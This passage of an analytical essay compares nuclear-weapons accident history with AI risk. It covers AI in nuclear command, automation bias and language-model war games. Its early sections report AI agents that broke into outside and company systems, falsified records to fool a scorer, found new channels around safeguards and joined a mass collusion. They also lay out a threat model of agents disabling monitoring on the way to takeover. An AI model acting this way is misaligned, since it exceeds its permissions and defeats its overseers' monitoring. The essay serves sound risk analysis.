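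*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, describes a longer chain of events. Agents would first set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company and disable the monitoring meant to find it. They would then draw newer and more capable models into the operation. The company would hand over more and more of its work, including the development of its next models, and governments and armed forces would come to depend on the results. Cotra wrote in August that agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. Cotra felt that the attack, compared with the cheating known half a year before, was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

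That chain has too many steps for the attack to count as a near miss as Sagan's cases do. People could intervene at several points, and some of the steps depend on decisions that companies and governments have not yet made. The attack is more like the broken arrows in which the bomb had no nuclear core, where the accident exposed careless handling but an essential part of the disaster was missing.

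One part missing in July 2026 was a motive to deceive people. When agents explained why they wanted to falsify records, they always mentioned the automatic scorer and never human investigators. Cotra replies that they could easily have hidden their tracks better if they had been trying to fool people. The worry is fair because nobody can check a model's motives as confidently as Sandia's engineers could check whether a bomb had a core by taking it apart.

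The attack may still be useful as a warning. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares it with the Morris worm, a student's program that got out of control in 1988 and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Five weeks later, officials announced an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, which began with four part-time workers. Building an international network of such teams took until about 2005. The essay argues that accidents like these are inevitable, and valuable when people can work out what happened. That is sound for accidents a society can survive and understand, but Cotra doubts that the next group of agents would leave such a clear trail. Perrow advised abandoning a technology only if its accidents would be too terrible to learn from.

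### Using AI to check AI

Developers increasingly rely on AI models to monitor other AI models, which may repeat the problem of backups that share a fault. In METR's investigation, for example, the agents' records were too long for people to read in full, so METR gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that METR did not catch for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. METR noticed no lies but "cannot rule out" that the model misled it.

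The agents did little to restrain one another. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack joined in, even though agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They were copies of only two models, so hundreds of them offered far less protection than hundreds of independent guards would have.

OpenAI has some evidence on the other side. After the incident, it ran its review system, in which a second model examines risky actions before they happen, on a sample of the agents' records. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, but OpenAI had not used it during the test. The result may overstate how well the system works, since OpenAI already knew what it was looking for. Even so, a check can help without being fully independent. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are unrelated, both will miss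 1%. If the second misses half of whatever the first misses, both will miss 5%, which is five times as many but still half of what one monitor would miss alone. The benefit of a second monitor therefore depends on how much the errors of real models overlap, which the July incident cannot settle. A physical break in the network shares fewer weaknesses with a model than a second model does.

### Drift and concealment

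The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the "normalization of deviance" in a study of the *Challenger* disaster. People break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and breaking it gradually becomes normal. Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) that AI companies are prone to the same drift. They trace it to four mechanisms in three earlier disasters, none of which involved nuclear weapons.

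One mechanism is production pressure. NASA's schedule had slipped so often that engineers who wanted to delay *Challenger* had to prove the launch was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. A second is false assurance from past success. Each shuttle flight that survived damage to its seals made the next easier to approve. A third is structural secrecy, where the division of work keeps information from the people who need it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators handled minor faults informally for years, and nobody with the authority to act saw the pattern. Finally, independent oversight can erode. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, and one of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019.

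Barkett and colleagues see all four in AI development. Competition makes safety tests look like delays, and each release without a disaster weakens the case for stricter standards. Warnings from safety staff may not reach the people who decide on releases. AI companies also write and enforce the policies meant to restrain them.

The paper acknowledges that "consistency is not proof". Resignations by safety researchers and rewritten safety policies are what drift would produce, but organisational learning could produce them too. To distinguish the two, the paper proposes checking whether companies revise their policies after new safety findings or after moves by their competitors. Nobody has yet done this systematically.

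A further weakness is that all three cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often drift leads to one. The nuclear record helps because it includes drift that did not end in catastrophe. Sagan found similar habits in the American military, and in the 1970s Pentagon officials explicitly treated the absence of an accidental detonation as a reason to replace unsafe weapons slowly. This suggests that drift is common in organisations that handle dangerous technology. Finding drift inside an AI company is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is near.

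OpenAI was more open than the officers who altered evidence at Malmstrom. It disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, a day after making the connection, and later gave outside investigators six days on its premises and more than a thousand records. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, so complete secrecy was no longer possible. According to METR, OpenAI confined the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators' remit also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response.

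METR also acknowledges that its investigators knew a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting them in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, the operators Sagan describes avoided reporting incidents for a similar reason, since being candid can harm the person who reports.

### The safeguards that people did adopt

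Schlosser's history also supports a more hopeful reading. The United States spent heavily on protecting its weapons, installed codes in hundreds of missile silos and required two people to be present for sensitive tasks. It accepted some loss of readiness to do this. Officials took their worries about airborne alert as far as the president, and the flights ended. Someone who knew in 1960 how the weapons were handled might reasonably have expected an accidental nuclear explosion by now.

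Individuals made a difference to this outcome. One-point safety and the strong-link/weak-link design required technical insight and engineers, such as Peurifoy and Stevens, who kept pressing for them. Some safeguards went ahead because someone had warned a superior in writing, and the superior would have been blamed for ignoring the warning. Pressure from journalists also helped, as did *Red Alert*, a novel about accidental nuclear war that made officials more willing to pay for prevention. AI researchers could use all of these methods.

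The main difficulty in applying the nuclear record to AI is that AI changes much faster than warheads do. Sandia formally warned about unsafe bombs in 1974, and one of the weapons that worried its engineers stayed on alert aircraft until 1990. A warhead changes little in 16 years, so a late repair still fits the weapon it was designed for. But AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a safeguard that took 16 years to win approval would arrive many model generations too late.

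### Where warheads and AI differ

The success of weapon safety devices is poor evidence that technical safeguards will contain AI, because a warhead has no goals and does not adapt to its safeguards. A weak link works because engineers can predict what heat will do to a capacitor, and because a fire does not search for a way around it. OpenAI's agents looked for a way around their safeguards and found a new channel about a day after testing resumed. The evidence about organisations is more relevant to AI, since people with budgets, deadlines and reputations run both technologies.

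Another difference is that states own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and sell it for a huge range of uses. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) accept the criticism that weapons are under central control and have clear physical limits, and they compare AI with civil nuclear power instead. Reactor operators, like AI companies, provide something useful that could cause more damage than they could pay for. Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's oversight system let serious problems persist despite formal compliance with the rules. Civil nuclear power is a closer match for commercial AI than weapons are, though a reactor, like a weapon, has no goals.

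The weapons record is still useful despite such differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and identifies three uses for the comparison that do not require the technologies to be alike. It supplies concepts, it warns of policies that failed or would not transfer, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously, because governments once considered international control of atomic energy. The studies mostly concern early control of the technology, international strategy, treaties, and safety regulation. Weapons accidents are not a main theme, but the accident record can serve the first two purposes well. The concept of "common-mode error" is useful to people who design AI monitors, and the history of false assurance is a warning to anyone who relies on a clean safety record. Neither use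 gives a probability of AI catastrophe, and Hatz notes that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can observe how often it would have turned out differently.

The worst outcomes also differ. Everyone understands what a nuclear explosion is, and an accident either causes one or does not. People disagree about what an AI catastrophe would look like, and it might develop gradually from smaller failures. That could give developers more accidents to learn from than nuclear engineers had, if they recognise them. Maas warned in 2018 that operators might not recognise a near miss with AI. On 27 June OpenAI's staff saw agents passing messages to one another and let the test continue. One study in Hatz's review recommends that companies decide in advance which events they must report.

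## Would AI in nuclear command make a mistaken launch more or less likely?

The nuclear record also matters to whether states should put AI into nuclear command and control. AI might then do some of the work of the officers who caught the false warnings of 1979 and 1980.

### Where AI could enter

AI could do four jobs in nuclear command. In early warning, it would read data from satellites and radars and judge whether an attack was under way. In intelligence analysis, it would help work out what an adversary is doing, often days or weeks before anyone faces a decision. It could also advise leaders by comparing their options and predicting how the enemy would respond. Finally, it could launch weapons without a human order. Many people would have to miss an error in intelligence analysis before it led to a launch, whereas an automatic launch system could act on an error without anyone reviewing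 it.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that outsiders do not know how any country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. But Shanahan, a retired American general, also quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", which sounds like such an intention. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, judged in June 2026 that nuclear integration was a secondary priority at the Pentagon.

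It is also hard to say where nuclear command ends. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate systems for it, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. Shanahan considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter those networks. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that as far as he could tell the Pentagon had no standing guidance on AI in nuclear command.

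### Petrov's decision

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched five missiles and, as *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) recounts, rated its confidence as "highest". Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a malfunction.

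Petrov later gave several reasons for treating the alarm as false. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so an opening strike of five made no sense to him. The satellite system was new, and he did not trust it. Ground radars had detected nothing, though missiles would have taken some minutes to come into view. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. No missiles arrived, and investigators concluded that the satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

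The Petrov case is good evidence for keeping someone in the system who knows things the sensors cannot detect. His best reason for doubting the alarm concerned American strategy, which the satellite data could not have shown. A programmer could have written a rule that five missiles are too few for a real attack, but only by anticipating the situation.

But the case doesn't show that Petrov's decision alone prevented a war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, goes too far in writing that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. Petrov could not launch anything, his superiors would still have had to act on his report, and the radars would soon have failed to confirm it. His reasoning could also have been wrong, since an attack meant to kill the Soviet leaders might have started with only a few missiles. Nor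 does his doubt show how often other officers would have doubted the warning. Petrov thought his colleagues, who were trained to follow orders, might have passed it on.

### How AI might prevent a mistake

People make many errors in war because they are tired, angry or badly trained, and Horowitz argues that algorithms could reduce the military's reliance on people. An AI system could also recognise a missile launch sooner. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and less from a nearby submarine, so even two extra minutes would matter to a leader. Horowitz thinks this time could allow more deliberate thought and reduce the pressure to act on a false warning. A military that rejects a good system out of distrust will fail to recognise the false warnings that the system would have caught.

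Lin adds that AI could resolve conflicting signals faster and help control who has access to the weapons. He considers AI safest where little is at stake, people have time to review its output, and they can isolate it if it fails. Predicting when a missile part will wear out is one such use.

Lin is less optimistic about combining all the warning data in one AI system. He argues that such a system would almost certainly have taken the 1979 exercise tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains all the data a real attack would produce. That is true if the AI received only the contaminated data, but an AI also connected to the unaffected sensors could have caught the error, as the officers did. The benefit depends on whether AI adds an independent check or makes all the checks depend on a single system.

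The leader may also never get the extra minutes. A military could use a faster warning to launch faster, and Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. The minutes matter most to a state that plans to launch before enemy missiles land. Missiles in fixed silos create pressure to do this because an attack could destroy them on the ground. Lin points out that eliminating these missiles would remove the need to launch them on warning. This would reduce the danger of a false alarm, whether or not AI produced it.

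### Should retaliation be automatic?

Another argument for automation is that it deters attack. An enemy may be tempted to strike first if it expects the other country's leader to be dead, or to see no point in retaliating once the country has been destroyed. An automatic system removes doubt about whether retaliation will follow.

*Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested part of this argument in a survey experiment. Participants read about a Russian nuclear threat against NATO. In one version, President Putin would make the final decision, and in the other, a computer would launch if it detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that the results suggest automated threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But leaders in a crisis may respond differently from people reading a description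 in a survey.

The Soviet Union developed a partly automatic system called Perimeter. In most accounts, which Horowitz summarises, it would detect a nuclear attack and then check whether the General Staff was still responding. If not, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send the order by rocket. Experts disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed. A single accident could produce both signs of an attack, as a nuclear explosion at Thule might have done. Full automation makes the threat of retaliation more credible by removing the people who could recognise such a mistake.

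### When people stop checking

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz describes research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitored a system, some with the help of a very reliable but imperfect aid. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not point out, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

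More reliable machines can make this worse. If a machine is right 999 times out of 1,000, checking it nearly always seems like wasted effort, and people get little practice at finding its errors. A good record can also lead them to overestimate the chance that an alarm is real. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about 1% of its alarms are real, but an operator who has seen it perform correctly for 20 years may still believe one. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000 each day, about 91% of the alarms would be real. The right response to an alarm therefore depends on a judgement about politics, and people are most likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, when believing it is most dangerous.

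A survey experiment for an undergraduate thesis put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. Each saw five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 warning indicators for each, and had one minute and 45 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators suggested little danger, but advice that was presented as an AI's, though the experimenter had written it, gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a strike.

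Of the people whose AI had been reliable in the earlier rounds, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those with no AI. In a third group, who had seen the AI make one obvious mistake in an earlier round, 9.1% launched. Showing operators how a system fails may therefore keep them from trusting it too much.

These groups were small. About 11 people launched in the first group, compared with 3 and 4 in the others. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and clicking a button in a survey is very different from working in a real command post. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so participants may have been deferring to any adviser with a good record, not just an AI. The experiment is decent evidence that the effect exists, but weak evidence of how large it would be among trained officers.

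Horowitz expects automation bias to fade. In his model, people first trust a new technology too much, then too little after accidents, and finally learn what it can do. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which he wrote with Lauren Kahn, supports part of this model. People with a little knowledge of AI were overconfident in it, and greater knowledge reduced that overconfidence. But people learn from feedback, and officers who monitor for nuclear attack get very little. False alarms are rare and there has never been a real attack to detect, so officers would probably have to learn from simulated failures.

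### Few real attacks, and an enemy who cheats

The AI would have the same difficulty, because there has never been a large nuclear missile attack and engineers would have to train a warning system on simulations. Data from missile tests and space launches should help it recognise a rocket, but telling an attack from an accident or an exercise is much harder. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely here. A system trained on peacetime data could fail in a crisis, when forces move in ways its training data doesn't include.

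An adversary could also deceive the AI by hacking a warning system or feeding it false signals. Shanahan worries that adversaries could fabricate recordings of leaders or corrupt the military's communications. Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, told a conference in August that simple AI tools were already undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. Defense One (2026) reports that his staff had played tricks on him with AI fakes that outsiders probably couldn't have detected. If leaders stop believing digital information, they may disregard a true report that no attack is happening.

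AI outside nuclear command could leave leaders less time to decide whether to launch. If conventional weapons operate at machine speed, a government may fear losing a war before it has time to think, and let commanders launch sooner. In one of Lin's scenarios, an AI with authority to attack satellites destroys some that serve both the enemy's conventional and nuclear forces. The enemy could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. AI that tracked missile submarines could create similar pressure, though Horowitz doubts that anyone can track them well enough.

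### Simulated crises

Payne had language models play national leaders in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Claude Sonnet 4 escalated to using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 was usually passive in games without a deadline and escalated to tactical use in 17% of them, but it escalated that far in every game with a deadline. This is worrying for anyone who wants AI advice in a crisis, because crises usually have deadlines. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain some of the difference.

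In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising alerts, which do not involve using a weapon. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, and a model chose it deliberately in only one. Much of the press coverage was misleading. For example, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats the claim that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time.

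The other two resulted from a rule meant to represent accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more severe one. A LessWrong essay, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents only increased the violence. They happened 46 times, and the published totals include them. In the two games that ended in all-out war by accident, GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain the mistake. The objection is sound, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

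The games also rewarded aggression, and every one had a winner. Only models played, so the results cannot show whether people would have been more careful, but Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which older models were more aggressive than national security experts. None of this directly tests whether AI would spot a false warning. The simulation is better evidence against asking such models what to do in a crisis than against using AI to check sensors.

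The LessWrong essay suggests an AI that could veto a launch but never start one. This would make a mistaken launch less likely, as long as relying on the veto did not make people careless. But the AI would sometimes block a launch that a leader had ordered for good reason, so the always/never dilemma would remain.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. The report was false, according to the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

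ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises how it happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated it. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned how the analyst had produced it and discovered the error. They called off the operation.

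All of this comes from four anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces parts of the CNN story. Two sources describe armed personnel preparing to board, and two describe aircraft already in the air. Only one source said that the intelligence report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and nobody has established what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

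The incident nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers. It did not involve a nuclear command system, and a confrontation would have needed many more steps to become a nuclear war. An analyst can also misread a cargo list without a chatbot, and nobody knows whether AI makes such errors more common. But the official format made the chatbot's answer look like reliable intelligence, and nobody checked it until the operation was about to begin.

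### Who decides, and on what information?

Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons. Horowitz gives a good reason to expect this to continue, which is that leaders want to control escalation themselves and militaries want weapons that do what they order. Perimeter is only a partial exception, since people would probably still have carried out the launch.

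AI could still contribute to a mistaken launch even if a leader makes the decision. Lin imagines a chain of command in which AI does everything from reading the sensors to recommending a response, and a president then says yes or no with no information except what the AI supplies. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know that AI has influenced the intelligence they receive. The officials in the Chinese ship case learned about the chatbot only when they investigated. Shanahan wants the US government to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would tell officials which reports need checking, but they would still need time and independent information to check them.

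These replies are stronger than the reassurance. Letting AI decide whether to launch is the easiest danger to recognise and forbid, and there is already wide agreement against it. But even if that ban holds, a leader could still order a mistaken launch after believing a false report from an AI system.

### Promises of human control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could extend this promise to early warning and intelligence. But the policy does not define what the human must do, so the president Lin describes, who can only say yes or no, might satisfy it. Britain and France have made similar promises.

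Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such understanding between the United States and China, but it is not binding. It also covers only the decision itself, so it still allows the use of AI to interpret radar signals, which the AI could misread. Shanahan also points out that the draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

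Chatham House suggests extending the Biden–Xi agreement to all nuclear-armed states, or having leaders make separate declarations. Lin doubts that states can agree on limits to military AI, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without examining its code, which a government could easily disguise. This is a serious objection to limits on AI that gives one side an advantage, but it matters less for a promise not to automate launch, since every government has its own reason to avoid starting a nuclear war by mistake.

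That reason is weaker for a government that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike. Horowitz therefore expects states such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. Russia has also shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles. None of the promises Lin lists comes from these three countries.
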